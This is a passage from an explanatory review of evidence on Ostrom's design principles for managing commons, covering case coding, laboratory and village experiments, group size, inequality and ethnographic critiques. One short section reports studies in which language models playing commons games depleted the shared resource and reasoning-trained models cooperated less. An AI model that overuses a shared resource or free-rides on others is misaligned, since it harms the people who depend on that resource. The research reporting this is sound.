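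The team that recoded the 69 cases usually assigned three people to each one. The team's account, *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons* (Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues, 2016), explains that a "case" might be a single paragraph in a regional study, or sentences scattered through a long document. Some cases had plenty of information on how the users got along but too little on the state of the resource. The earlier team had not published its criteria for choosing and dividing the texts, which made its results hard to reproduce. Barnett and colleagues reported that agreement between the two teams' coding was low.

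Results also differed between versions of the same team's review. In the 2009 version, Cox and colleagues counted 44 cases in favour of the conflict-resolution principle and 2 against. A year later, with a different set of studies and a revised coding scheme, they counted 32 in favour and 10 against. Most cases still supported the principle, but any ranking of the principles by strength depends heavily on which studies reviewers include and how they code them.

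Language models could make it easy to code every case several times. In January 2024, Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and Elicit, a tool built for research papers. They used both to answer 11 questions about each of 33 papers on Pacific fisheries, including how the community monitors its fishery and makes decisions (*Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, 2025). The trial tested the method, not Ostrom's principles.

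Human readers found an answer in 74 per cent of the 363 combinations of paper and question. A single run of GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them 63 per cent of the time on whether the paper contained an answer. This is hardly better than the 59 per cent or so expected by chance from two readers who find answers that often. Elicit gave an answer in more than 99 per cent of combinations. The models' answers were often good, and Elicit's scored above the evaluators' standard for acceptable quality. Spillias and colleagues rechecked 56 disputed answers and found that the models were right in 28, often with details that the human reader had missed. The models had clearly misread the question in 7.

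A tool that almost never leaves a blank is hazardous for coding commons cases, because it would enter data where information is missing. But both tools are more than two years old, so the trial is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

### Araral's critique

In 2014 the political scientist Eduardo Araral criticised how Cox and his co-authors had specified their variables. He objected, among other things, to their dividing principle 1 into boundaries around the users and boundaries around the resource. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a list of people entitled to fish is of little use unless everyone knows which waters it covers. In the recoded cases, successful communities with a clear group of users almost always had a clearly bounded resource as well, and a separate phi value for each kind of boundary does not measure the effect of having both.

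Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold (2016) replied to Araral in *Design principles in commons science*. They disputed some of his facts but accepted two of his larger points, that their method had not separated the effects of variables that affect one another and that it had treated different outcomes as the same. A fishery can keep its fish, for example, while its members fight. They added that both problems also apply to Ostrom's own work and to the field as a whole.

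### Which cases get written up, and which way the cause runs

Coders can only work with cases that somebody chose to study and publish. Suppose that 100 villages have guards and 100 don't, and that guards make no difference, so 50 villages in each group succeed and 50 fail. Researchers like cases with a clear lesson, so they write up 40 of the guarded successes and 40 of the unguarded failures, but only 10 guarded failures and 10 unguarded successes. Phi is then 0.6 in the published cases, although it is 0 across all 200 villages.

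Nobody has shown that selection in the commons literature is this severe, and the favourable results from authors who never mentioned the principles make it less likely. But Cox and colleagues found studies partly through the library of Ostrom's institute and by following citations, which could over-represent authors who shared her approach. Barnett and colleagues suggested that comparisons like these may be better described as analyses of what researchers have written about the commons.

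The condition of the resource may also affect which institutions people adopt. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with a guard were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers were hiring guards because their forests were in trouble. In such places a comparison will make guards look useless or harmful even if they help. Comparisons can also overstate how much institutions help, because success may come first. A fishery with plenty of fish can afford to pay monitors, and its members have less to fight about.

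Most of the coded cases describe a single period, so they rarely show whether the principles or the success came first. Some researchers have since avoided this problem by choosing at random which villages get monitoring.

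## Experiments in the laboratory and in villages: talk, punishment and monitoring

In an experiment, researchers decide which groups may talk or fine one another, so the rule always comes before the result. They first ran these experiments in the laboratory, where students played for small sums and a number on a screen represented the commons. Later they ran them in villages.

### A commons with eight users

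Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people can keep agreements that no outsider enforces. In their game eight players each receive the same number of tokens every round, either 10 or 25. A player can put a token to work at a fixed return of 5 units, much as he might take a job at a set wage, or he can put it into a shared resource. If the group puts in *X* tokens altogether, the resource returns

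*F*(*X*) = 23*X* − 0.25*X*²,

and each player gets a share in proportion to the tokens he put in. The first few tokens earn almost 23 units each, but every extra token lowers the return on all the others.

The group does best with 36 tokens in the resource. Each of them could have earned 5 units elsewhere, so the group's gain from using the resource is

*G*(*X*) = *F*(*X*) − 5*X* = 18*X* − 0.25*X*².

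One more token adds about 18 − 0.5*X* to this gain. That falls to zero at *X* = 36, where the gain is 324.

A player who considers only his own gain puts in more tokens than is best for the group. If he puts in *x* tokens and the group's total is *X*, he gains *x*(18 − 0.25*X*), and one more token adds about 18 − 0.25*X* − 0.25*x*. He counts the lower return on his own tokens but not on anybody else's. If all eight players do this, *X* = 8*x*, and the extra gain reaches zero at *x* = 8. The group then puts in 64 tokens and gains 128, which is 39 per cent of what it could have had. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only his own choice. Standard theory predicts it in every round of a game with a fixed end.

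Net yield is the group's gain as a percentage of the best possible gain. It reaches zero at 72 tokens. Beyond that point, the players would have earned more by leaving the resource alone.

Ostrom (2002) summarised the results in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*. Players who could not talk overused the resource, as the theory predicts. Net yield averaged 34 per cent in groups with 10 tokens each and 21 per cent in groups with 25. The theory did much worse at predicting individuals. It predicts that each player will put in 8 tokens, and the average came close to that, but in many sessions nobody put in 8. It also predicts that the number of tokens people hold will make no difference, since players in both groups had at least 8, but groups with more tokens overused the resource more.

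Ostrom thought that players who cannot talk to each other roughly resemble the many unorganised users of an international commons. She noted that the users of a resource within one country are often few enough to meet.

### Why talk works

Game theorists call a promise that nobody can enforce "cheap talk". A player gains by breaking it and the others cannot punish him, so in theory talking should not change what players do. The experimenters let some groups talk, but each player still made his choices anonymously afterwards, and nobody enforced the group's agreements. The table gives the results for players with 25 tokens.

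| What players could do | Net yield | Net yield after fees and fines | Rate of breaking agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Punish, but not talk | 37% | 9% | – |
| Talk once, with punishment imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% | – |
| Talk, then vote for punishment | 93% | 90% | 4% |

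With 10 tokens each, players who could talk repeatedly reached 99 per cent. Some groups had to raise money among themselves before they could talk, and still reached about 80 per cent.

Players used the time to work out the best total and divide it among themselves. When the next total was too high, they knew somebody had cheated, but not who, and they scolded the whole group. Working out the best total was the least important part. When another researcher, Moir, told players which joint strategy would earn them the most, overuse changed for one round and then returned to its earlier level.

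The players lacked a reason to believe that the others would hold back too. An agreement gives them a little reason to believe it, and seeing the group's total match the agreement gives them more. A farmer who watches his neighbours and catches nobody breaking the rules also gains reason to believe they are holding back.

Talk worked less well for players with 25 tokens because they had more to gain by cheating. Their cheating could also do more damage to the group's yield. Using the function above, suppose a group agrees on 36 tokens, with four players putting in 5 each and four putting in 4 each. A player who owes 4 gains 36 units if he keeps his word. If he has only 10 tokens, he can gain at most 75 by cheating, and the group as a whole still gets 97 per cent of the best yield. If he has 25 tokens, he can gain 100 by putting in 20, and the group gets only 80 per cent. Ostrom compared the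 two situations to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and with chainsaws.

### Punishment with and without talk

In another version of the game, players could see what each of the others had put in and could pay a fee to fine one of them. They knew one another only by computer numbers and could not discuss the new rule. They punished often, though selfish players would have left this to others. They mostly fined the heaviest users, and they punished more when the fee was low. Overuse fell, but after fees and fines groups ended with 9 per cent, less than half of what they had earned when they could not punish.

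That figure overstates how much a village loses by punishing people. In the laboratory the fine leaves the group, but in Valencia or Hirano the guards or the village kept it, so the community as a whole lost only the time and effort spent catching offenders. But players in the laboratory can't refuse to pay, whereas in a village someone has to collect the fine, for example by taking a cow.

Groups that talked and then voted for punishment did best, and spent only 3 points on it. But the 93 per cent comes only from groups that voted in favour, which may have been more cooperative to begin with. When the experimenter imposed punishment and the group talked once, it got 67 per cent after costs, which is better than talking once without punishment but slightly worse than talking repeatedly without it.

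Later experiments found less benefit from punishment. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, the economists Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan found that punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not the players could also talk, while talk alone raised both. Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, replaced the formula with tokens that regrow on a screen while players race to collect them. Their players also paid to punish, but punishment did not increase the harvest unless they could also talk.

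People also punish cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game with groups in 16 places. In some places players fined generous contributors about as much as low contributors, and in some this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Fining generous contributors was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. If a village lets everyone punish without first agreeing on what to punish, cooperation could improve or the benefit could be lost in the same way.

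### Can a group learn to punish well?

In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024) used the regrowing tokens to test whether beginners can learn. They put 288 American students into groups of four. Each token was worth 2 cents, and tokens spread into neighbouring empty squares, faster where they were dense. A group that waited and then thinned the clusters could collect about 548 tokens in a four-minute round, while a group that rushed often stripped the grid in under a minute and got about 232.

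In some groups, players could fine one another but not talk during the first three rounds. Each fine cost the player imposing it 2 cents and the player fined 4 cents. In the two conditions that began this way, median harvests after penalties were 209 and 212 tokens. Groups that could neither talk nor fine had medians of 204 and 215, so the power to punish made no visible difference by itself. Once all these groups could talk, their median rose from 211 to 378 tokens.

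The researchers also gave half of the groups guidance based on Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions and the hearings that often go with it. They told these groups to discuss whether, how and why to use penalties, to hear both the punisher and the punished, and to settle complaints politely. Guided groups collected a median of 398 tokens during the talking rounds, compared with 348 for the rest. The gap was widest among groups that had begun by fining one another without talking, which collected 421 with guidance and 352 without.

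Both sets of groups had the same bad start but drew very different lessons from it. Of the groups given guidance, 58 per cent set up a system of penalties, compared with 8 per cent of those without it. Nearly half of the groups without guidance never reached any decision about penalties. The best harvests came from groups whose members agreed to jointly fine anyone who cheated, since, as one player pointed out, it is hard to retaliate against three people.

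Most groups that could talk from the first round chose not to use penalties and did fairly well. DeCaro and colleagues thought this moderate success kept the groups from discovering what penalties could add. They concluded that beginners may need both to see enforcement go wrong and to have help thinking about why.

The evidence that the guidance mattered is stronger than the evidence that the bad experience did. Guided groups that had started with no enforcement reached 395, not far below 421, and each condition had only 11 to 14 groups. Some of the guidance's effect is unsurprising, since players told to discuss penalties were likely to use them more. The guidance covered hearings and reasons, not the size of the fine, so it is still unclear whether rising penalties work better than flat ones.

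### When seeing what others take does harm

Most of these games tell players what the group has taken, which real users have to find out for themselves. More information does not always help. In some earlier commons games, players who saw what each member took and earned took more than players who saw only the total. They copied the highest earner in the group, who also took the most.

In *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (2020), Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues had 104 students in Montpellier play a game in groups of four, taking from a shared resource. In some groups, the computer showed what everyone had taken. In others, each player chose whether to reveal their own figure, and these groups took less on average. The researchers had expected players who took little to reveal their figures and those who took a lot to hide theirs, so that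 conditional cooperators, who hold back if others do, would see mostly good examples.

In a further version, players could publish a false figure. This worked as well as honest disclosure over the 20 rounds, but the least cooperative players began to use it to their advantage, and Dubois and colleagues thought the benefit might fade. The experiment had only 26 groups in all, but the result is a reason not to assume that principle 4 works through visibility alone. Farmers in Valencia could see a neighbour take too much water, and could also take him to the Thursday court.

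### Commons games among language models

Researchers have also put language models in the users' place. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave groups of models a shared resource, such as a fishing lake. All but the most capable models of the time ruined it, and the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication again mattered a great deal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had models play a public goods game in which they could choose to play under a system of punishment. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, cooperated less than some of the ordinary ones. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are out of date. Language models are also hard to compare with students, because they have no earnings to take home and were very likely trained on the work of Hardin and Ostrom.

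### What an hour in a laboratory cannot test

The students in Ostrom's experiments earned $15 to $25 for a session of an hour or an hour and a half. Honesty is easy when so little is at stake and nobody loses a year's crop by keeping his word, so the results don't show whether an agreement would survive a drought like the one at Shiwa.

The short horizon probably biases the results the other way, toward less cooperation. The players are strangers who part after the session, so they have no reputation to protect, and their families will not need the resource. Many still keep their agreements, and villagers have more reason to. But an hour is too short to show whether people get tired of monitoring each other, or whether a rule outlasts the people who made it.

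Each group also has only four or eight members, all with the same number of tokens, and no other groups or officials to deal with. The experiments therefore do not test government recognition or nested layers (principles 7 and 8). Even *Playing nice in the sandbox*, a 2020 paper on experiments with unequal players, recommended field trials before anyone relies on such mechanisms in policy.

### Monitoring by lot in six countries

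Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these field trials, reported in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They randomly assigned 400 communities to receive a monitoring programme and compared them with 347 that did not receive one. Governments and non-governmental organisations brought the idea to these communities, whereas earlier studies covered communities that had taken up monitoring on their own.

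| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Urban surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
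| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

In every country the organisers trained local monitors, paid them to report for at least a year and passed the findings on to residents. The organisers began with community workshops everywhere except China. They measured the results using satellite images of the forests, electricity use at the wells and samples of the water.

Taking the six trials together, Slough and colleagues found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and made users more satisfied and better informed, all "by modest amounts". In a policy brief with the same title, Bhumi Purohit reported that the effects were largest where overuse was most severe.

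Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, the researchers' term for people's disapproval of damaging the resource and their willingness to help protect it. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, a difference the researchers attributed to the institutions that were already in place. If monitoring had worked mainly by reassuring people who cooperate when others do, stewardship should have risen more widely.

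In five of the countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities monitored in every quarter. In Brazil far fewer did, and the number fell during the year. Purohit mentioned that the partner organisations had a weaker local presence and that the measuring instruments did not work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* also linked low uptake to the effort of coordinating, whether among the leaders or across the whole community. That fits Ostrom's account of users who weigh the benefit of new rules against the effort of making and keeping them. Groundwater is also hard to measure, which adds to the effort and makes the benefit harder to see.

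### A Ugandan forest and the forest next door

The trial in Uganda came close to testing principle 4 by itself. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) covers 110 villages with legal rights to manage a forest. Most of Ostrom's other principles were already at least partly in place there, including clear boundaries, graduated penalties and ways of settling disputes. The villages generally lacked monitors accountable to the users, which had been closely associated with success in the coded cases. Somebody patrolled the forest at least once a week in three villages out of four, but it was usually an outsider, and only 8 per cent of the villages had volunteers of their own.

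In each village that received the programme, six residents learned to record felled trees, cut branches, grazing and charcoal-making along paths into the forest. Every month they presented their findings at a village meeting and put up a poster. In these villages 74 per cent of households said that somebody measured the forest, compared with 28 per cent elsewhere. Yet forest use did not fall detectably, and the estimated effects were under a tenth of a standard deviation.

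Satellite images suggested a possible reason. Monitored areas lost 0.2 per cent of their forest, compared with 0.4 per cent in the comparison villages. That saved about 450 square metres per village, although the result depends on how the analysis adjusts for similarities between neighbouring patches of forest. Losses were about one and a half times as high as in the comparison villages in the less closely watched forest nearby, and about three times as high beside neighbouring villages. Together, these extra losses came to 12,600 square metres per village, 28 times the area that monitoring had saved.

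Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively concluded that some villagers were afraid of getting caught and went to cut wood elsewhere. They had set out this possibility in advance. People who cut less because they have agreed to should do so everywhere, while people who are only avoiding the monitors will cut in unmonitored areas instead. Researchers who had measured only the monitored forest might have missed this shift and reported a success.

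The Ugandan monitors also had different incentives from Ostrom's. The researchers paid them to deliver reports, whereas a farmer waiting for his turn at the water loses out if he fails to stop a cheat. Ostrom described a model of irrigation in which monitors keep theft in check only if the reward for catching a thief makes watching worthwhile. The trial is good evidence that paid monthly surveys did not protect these forests within a year, but weaker evidence against the kind of monitoring she found in Spain and Japan.

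A year may also be too short, and monitoring alone may not be enough, but a longer and broader programme was similarly disappointing. In *Community-based rangeland management in Namibia improves resource governance*, Coppock, Karlan and colleagues randomly assigned four years of support for managing shared pasture and cattle. Governance improved, and the improvement lasted, but the land and the economic results did not get better. Coders who count a well-run association as a success would therefore have classified these communities differently from coders who judge success by the condition of the pasture.

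### Who does the patrolling

For *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) had members of 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia play a game for money. Each player could make their contribution depend on what the other player gave. The researchers classed those who gave more when the other player gave more as conditional cooperators. The share of conditional cooperators varied widely from group to group.

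Groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. These members also spent more time on patrol, at their own expense. Ostrom had described users like these, and here their behaviour in a game correlated with the condition of actual forests. This may help explain the weak results in Uganda, since an outside organisation can pay for patrols more easily than it can supply people who would patrol without pay.

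Unlike the monitoring in Uganda, conditional cooperators were not assigned to groups at random. People in a group whose forest is doing well have seen their neighbours keep the rules, which may have made them more willing to cooperate.

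## Surveys of forests and irrigation systems: group size, inequality and power

The laboratory groups had four or eight members, usually with equal means. Community forests in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh each serve between one and 1,200 households, some of which own far more than others. Surveys of many such groups can test the common belief that small groups of equals cooperate best.

### Olson's two predictions

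The belief owes much to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson predicted that large groups would usually fail to act in their common interest, because each member gets only a small share of the benefit from his own contribution. He also predicted that a group could succeed if one member had so much at stake that he would gain even if he contributed everything himself and the others benefited without contributing.

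Suppose a canal gate costs 100 to repair, and the repair is worth 400 to all the farmers combined. With three equal farmers, it is worth 133 to each, so any of them would gain by paying for it alone. With ten equal farmers, it is worth only 40 to each, so none of them would. But if one of the ten owns half the land, the repair is worth 200 to him, so he pays for it and the other nine pay nothing. In general, a member who gets a share *s* of a benefit *V* will pay the whole cost *C* if *sV* > *C*.

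Ostrom agreed that powerful users can get a group organised in this way if they want the same things as the rest. *Playing nice in the sandbox* describes an objection from Pranab Bardhan and Jeff Dayton-Johnson, who thought Olson's argument held only under certain conditions, such as when the resource needs maintenance or has large start-up costs, as with a gate. One rich farmer would find it harder to stop overuse, because his neighbours may take whatever water he leaves in the canal.

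### Why middle-sized groups may do best

More members can share the cost of a guard, but they are harder to organise and to watch. Take an invented village where a forest guard earns 900 a year. Each of the *n* households pays 900/*n*. They must also agree on who owes what and chase those who don't pay, and suppose this costs each household 1 for every member of the group. The total cost per household is

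900/*n* + *n*.

This comes to 100 in a group of 10, 60 in a group of 30, and 100 in a group of 90. If a guarded forest is worth 80 to each household, only groups of 14 to 66 will hire a guard. The upper limit is lower if each household gets less from the forest as more households share it.

The limits depend on how quickly the burden on each member rises with effort. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that lobby against each other for a prize. If the burden rises at least as fast as the square of a member's effort, larger groups are more effective, even when members must divide the prize among themselves. When the burden equals the square of effort, a total effort *E* split equally among *n* people imposes a total burden of *E*²/*n*, which falls as the group grows. The same could be true of night patrols, since a tenth night without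 sleep is worse than the first, but the model has no shared resource that members can deplete.

Ostrom reported that Shui Yan Tang found no relationship between the number of users and performance in irrigation systems with 7 to 300 users. Wai Fung Lam also found none in Nepal, where systems had up to 475 users. These results don't rule out that medium-sized groups perform best, because a test for a steady rise or fall can miss a peak in the middle.

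Arun Agrawal found signs of such a curve among forest councils in the Kumaon Himalaya in India. Small groups did less of the monitoring their forests needed than moderately sized groups did. He and Sanjeev Goyal returned to the point in a 2001 article on hired monitors, and Amy Poteete and Ostrom also described a curved relationship in 2004. But Yang, Liu and colleagues objected in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (2013) that Agrawal had plotted group size against collective action without allowing for other differences between the groups.

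Their own study comes from the Wolong giant panda reserve in Sichuan, China. From 2001 the reserve's managers paid about 1,100 households to watch over parcels of forest, alone or in groups of up to 16. If inspectors found illegal logging, every household in the group lost the same amount of pay, unless the group had reported the culprit. Households could not choose their parcels or partners, so the keenest ones could not sort themselves into groups of the size they preferred.

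From a sample of 156 households, Yang and colleagues estimated that those in groups of eight or nine did the most monitoring, about nine days' work a year each. Across 151 parcels, forest cover grew most between 2001 and 2007, by 15.8 per cent, where nine households shared the monitoring. Their coefficients imply a gain of about 9 per cent for a household on its own and 10 or 11 per cent for a group of 16. Only two parcels had 15 or 16 households, but the relationship between group size and forest growth was still curved when the researchers left them out.

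Larger groups had more members who did no monitoring, but they were also more likely to punish such members, which reduced the shirking. On the published coefficients, though, the extra punishment offsets only a little over a third of the extra shirking at every group size. The analysis supports the idea that size has opposing effects but does not explain why effort peaks in groups of eight or nine.

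Nine households is unlikely to be the best group size elsewhere. The Wolong reserve had money to pay its groups and inspect their work, and most villages don't. Groups in the Himachal Pradesh survey averaged 117 households, and Yang and colleagues listed that survey among those in which larger groups did better.

Some historical evidence also suggests an upper limit on group size. Hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps held forests and pastures in common for centuries. According to Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation*, their average size stayed stable between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries, while the region's population more than doubled. Communities that grew too large split up. They may have split to keep cooperation going, but they may also have split because some people lived too far from the old pastures.

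### When guarded forests look worse

In the Himachal Pradesh survey, forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards when their forests were already in trouble. Agrawal and Chhatre (2006), in *Explaining Success on the Commons*, surveyed 95 community forests, only 15 of which had a guard. They rated each forest from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) by averaging the opinions of upper- and lower-caste men and women, a forest department guard and their own investigators. In 30 forests they also measured trees, and the ratings correlated fairly well with tree density (0.68).

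Such a survey can mislead if villages hire guards because their forests are already in poor condition. Suppose a guard raises a forest's condition score by half a point, but villages hire one only when the score has fallen to 2. Forests without guards score 3.5. The guarded forests improve to 2.5, still a full point below the rest. Anyone comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that guards harm forests.

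Knowing the condition of each forest before the guard arrived would correct the mistake. Yang and colleagues had this information, because they measured changes in forest cover and adjusted for how much forest each parcel had at the start. Surveys of group size can go wrong in the same way. For example, a thriving forest may attract new households, so that the large group appears to have caused the forest's good condition.

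Researchers can also mistake the effects of physical conditions for those of rules. A forest high on a north-facing slope may do well under almost any rules, because the ground is moist and few people can reach it. Agrawal and Chhatre found that such conditions mattered a great deal to the state of a forest. They warned that researchers who measure only a few causes will probably exaggerate the importance of those causes.

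### Wealth, position and culture

Members of a group can differ in wealth, culture, where they live along a canal or around a forest, and what else they could do for a living. In *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action*, Varughese and Ostrom (2001) compared 18 groups of forest users in Nepal. Differences in location, wealth and culture did not predict how well the groups cooperated. Varughese and Ostrom concluded that good rules can overcome such differences, as long as the people who control decisions gain from working to improve the rules.

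Whether that condition is met depends largely on the powerful. The study also covered only 18 groups. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to pass the usual 5 per cent test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, *Institutions and collective action*, another study of community forestry in Nepal, found no clear-cut effect of inequality either, and Lam found that differences in income did not significantly affect how well irrigation systems performed.

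However, *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, a study of 54 forest communities in Himachal Pradesh, found that very large differences in wealth can reduce cooperation. Cooperation did not depend on people sticking to their own caste, but it also suffered when the members best able to contribute had little reason to. For example, a rich household that cooks with gas can easily afford to help pay a guard but needs less firewood than its poorer neighbours.

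Ostrom observed that successful groups with unequal members seem to divide benefits and duties by the same formula. For example, a farmer with twice the land gets twice the water and does twice the work on the canal. Such proportional rules were also closely associated with success in the coded cases.

Such a bargain is harder to reach when some users have a better position than others. The farmers nearest the source at Kirindi Oya could take what they wanted, and any fair rota would have left them with less water. They would have had more reason to accept one if they had needed the farmers downstream to help clear the canal every year.

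Influence can be hard to interpret even when researchers measure it. At Wolong, households with strong ties to local leaders spent 54 per cent less labour on monitoring than others. Yang and colleagues knew of no case in which officials had ignored illegal logging, and thought that these households' standing kept loggers off their parcels. But the number of days worked would look much the same if these households had left the work to others.

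A group can also protect its resource but divide the proceeds unfairly, which studies that measure only the forest would miss. Imbo, Wehn and Irvine (2026), in *Determinants of Community Participation in Collective Management of Natural Resources*, reviewed 61 articles on sub-Saharan Africa and found that wealthier households often had more influence and took more of the benefits.

### Users who can leave

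Users with many other sources of income may prefer to exhaust a resource and move on. Ostrom gave the example of industrial fishing firms, which may care more about this year's profit from a fishing ground than about how long its fish will last. Local fishers who live off their catch have a strong interest in keeping the stock alive. Absentee livestock owners have similar conflicts with the herders who live on the land.

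The chance to leave also affects the rules that a group can agree on. Suppose a company and a village fish the same bay, and limits on the catch would make it worth 100 a year to the two together. Without limits the fish will soon be gone. If neither can go elsewhere and they split the gain evenly, each gets 50. If the company could earn 60 in other waters, it will accept nothing less. That leaves 40 to divide, and an even split gives the company 80 and the village 20. With alternatives worth *a* to the company and *b* to the village, the company gets

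*a* + (100 − *a* − *b*)/2.

The company has set most of the terms in its own favour without contributing any more to the bay. If it could earn 110 elsewhere, no division of 100 would persuade it to stay. The villagers might be glad to see it go, but a company that plans to leave has no reason to conserve the fish.

Powerful users can also block new rules. Ostrom noted that changing the rules is more likely to need the support of users with money and political connections. If the resource matters little to them, they may refuse to help, or may obstruct limits on their own business.

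### Few users, very unequal

Olson's prediction about a dominant member can apply to restraint as well as to repairs. In the laboratory game, eight selfish players with 10 tokens each gain 128 units between them out of a possible 324. Now give seven players 2 tokens each and the eighth player the other 66. The small players put in everything they have, 14 tokens in all. If the large player puts in *x*, he gains

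*x*(18 − 0.25(*x* + 14)) = *x*(14.5 − 0.25*x*),

which is greatest at *x* = 29. The group then uses 43 tokens and gains about 312 units, or 96 per cent of the best possible result. The large player holds back because overuse would lower the return on his own 29 tokens, and the small players have too few to undo his restraint. But each of them gains only 14.5 units, compared with 16 among selfish equals. The large player gets about 210.

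Fewer users also do less damage when all are equal. In the same game, *n* selfish players with enough tokens together get 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the best possible gain. Three players get 75 per cent of it, and two get 89 per cent.

Experiments give some support to the idea that inequality can help. *Playing nice in the sandbox* describes one in which 344 people in Britain and the Netherlands fished a simulated lake in groups of four for 40 rounds. Fijnanda van Klingeren, who ran it, expected unequal budgets to reduce cooperation, but they increased it. Cooperation fell when richer and poorer players were also on different teams, which she had created using a trivial criterion. People who had shown more trust beforehand, by sending money to a stranger who could keep it, also cooperated more. Divisions of caste or nationality go much deeper than these teams and could plausibly do more harm.

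Players with unequal resources also do better when they can talk. Ostrom described an experiment by Hackett, Schlager and Walker in which some players had three times as many tokens as others. Once they could talk, they agreed on rules that brought them close to the best result. But in public goods games, where players must contribute rather than limit what they take, unequal budgets tend to reduce contributions. One explanation is that poorer players expect richer players to give more, but the richer players don't do so.

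Van Klingeren's players used the same lake to the end, and the large player in the calculation holds back only because overuse hurts him in the same round. When the damage takes years to appear, a large user who will have left by then bears none of it. He has no more reason to hold back than a small user, and he can do far more harm.

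## Ethnographic and political critiques: custom, power and the search for a recipe

A survey can record how much land each household owns, but it usually takes long acquaintance with a place to learn who really makes decisions and why people obey. Some researchers with that experience came to doubt Ostrom's principles, or at least how governments and aid agencies were using them. One was Frances Cleaver, who studied water in Nkayi, a drought-prone district in western Zimbabwe, between 1992 and 1997.

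### Water in Nkayi

Officially, a committee ran each waterpoint in Nkayi. It usually had three women representing the users and one man representing authority. Trainers taught the members to hold elections and regular meetings, keep minutes and agree on by-laws, and gave them models to copy. They encouraged each community to think of the waterpoint as its own.

Cleaver's *There's a right way to do it* (1998) describes how people actually managed their water. They drew it from several sources over a wide area, partly because any one of them might dry up or break down. They believed that everyone should have at least enough to survive. All the adults who could come met to make important decisions, such as whether to ration a well or collect money for repairs. They talked until they agreed, and seldom voted. They also put off making rules for as long as they could, and would not ration a well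 until it was already drying up, even if this happened at the same time every year.

They were just as reluctant to punish. A formal penalty would have meant an unpleasant confrontation between neighbours, so people interpreted the rules loosely and relied on social and family pressure. In the conference paper *Moral Ecological Rationality, Institutions and the Management of Communal Resources*, Cleaver (1998) called the result "approximate compliance" and mentioned supernatural as well as social sanctions. Yet she judged the system broadly successful, because the supply and quality of the water largely held up under heavy use.

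In a later article that Cox and colleagues quote, her explanation was that people in Nkayi already cooperated in many other ways, through their families, shared farm labour, churches and savings clubs. The village that seemed best at managing water also farmed well and held frequent, cheerful social occasions.

Nkayi had no closed group of users (principle 1) and almost no formal penalties (principle 5), although its users did make their own rules (principle 3). A defender of Ostrom could count an uncle's disapproval as a mild first sanction, like the spoken warning that came before the cow jail in Nepal. But by that standard almost every village has graduated sanctions, and the principle no longer distinguishes successful commons from failed ones.

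A better reply is that people in Nkayi had little to gain by cheating. In the dry season they used at most 8 to 10 litres each a day at home, about half of what Cleaver considered desirable. They took little more from a fast-flowing borehole, and someone had to carry every litre. At Valencia, by contrast, a farmer could flood a field by leaving his gate open. Consensus and family pressure may therefore be enough to stop people taking a few extra buckets, but not to stop a farmer who could save his harvest by cheating. Cleaver's figures cover only domestic use, however, and cattle drink far more than people.

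### Bricolage and design

In later research on the Usangu plains in Tanzania, Cleaver developed her account of how such arrangements come about. In *Institutional Bricolage, Conflict and Cooperation in Usangu, Tanzania* (2001), she used the term institutional bricolage for the way people shape institutions out of existing social and cultural arrangements, often without meaning to. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had used *bricolage*, French for a handyman's improvised repairs, to describe a way of thinking.

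Cleaver and de Koning (2015), in *Furthering critical institutionalism*, gave the example of a women's savings group that also collects the water charge. The group did not form to manage water, but its members already meet and handle money together. Similarly, a community forest association may start helping members who fall ill.

A designer of institutions starts with a problem, such as an overused well, and looks for rules that would solve it. In bricolage, people adapt the relationships and authority they already accept to deal with the problem. The new arrangement has to look familiar, or people will not think it legitimate. Jessica de Koning identified three ways people respond when outsiders introduce formal rules. They may combine the rules with their own customs, adjust them to suit how they make a living, or assert their traditions against them. Two villages that receive the same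 by-laws can therefore end up with very different institutions.

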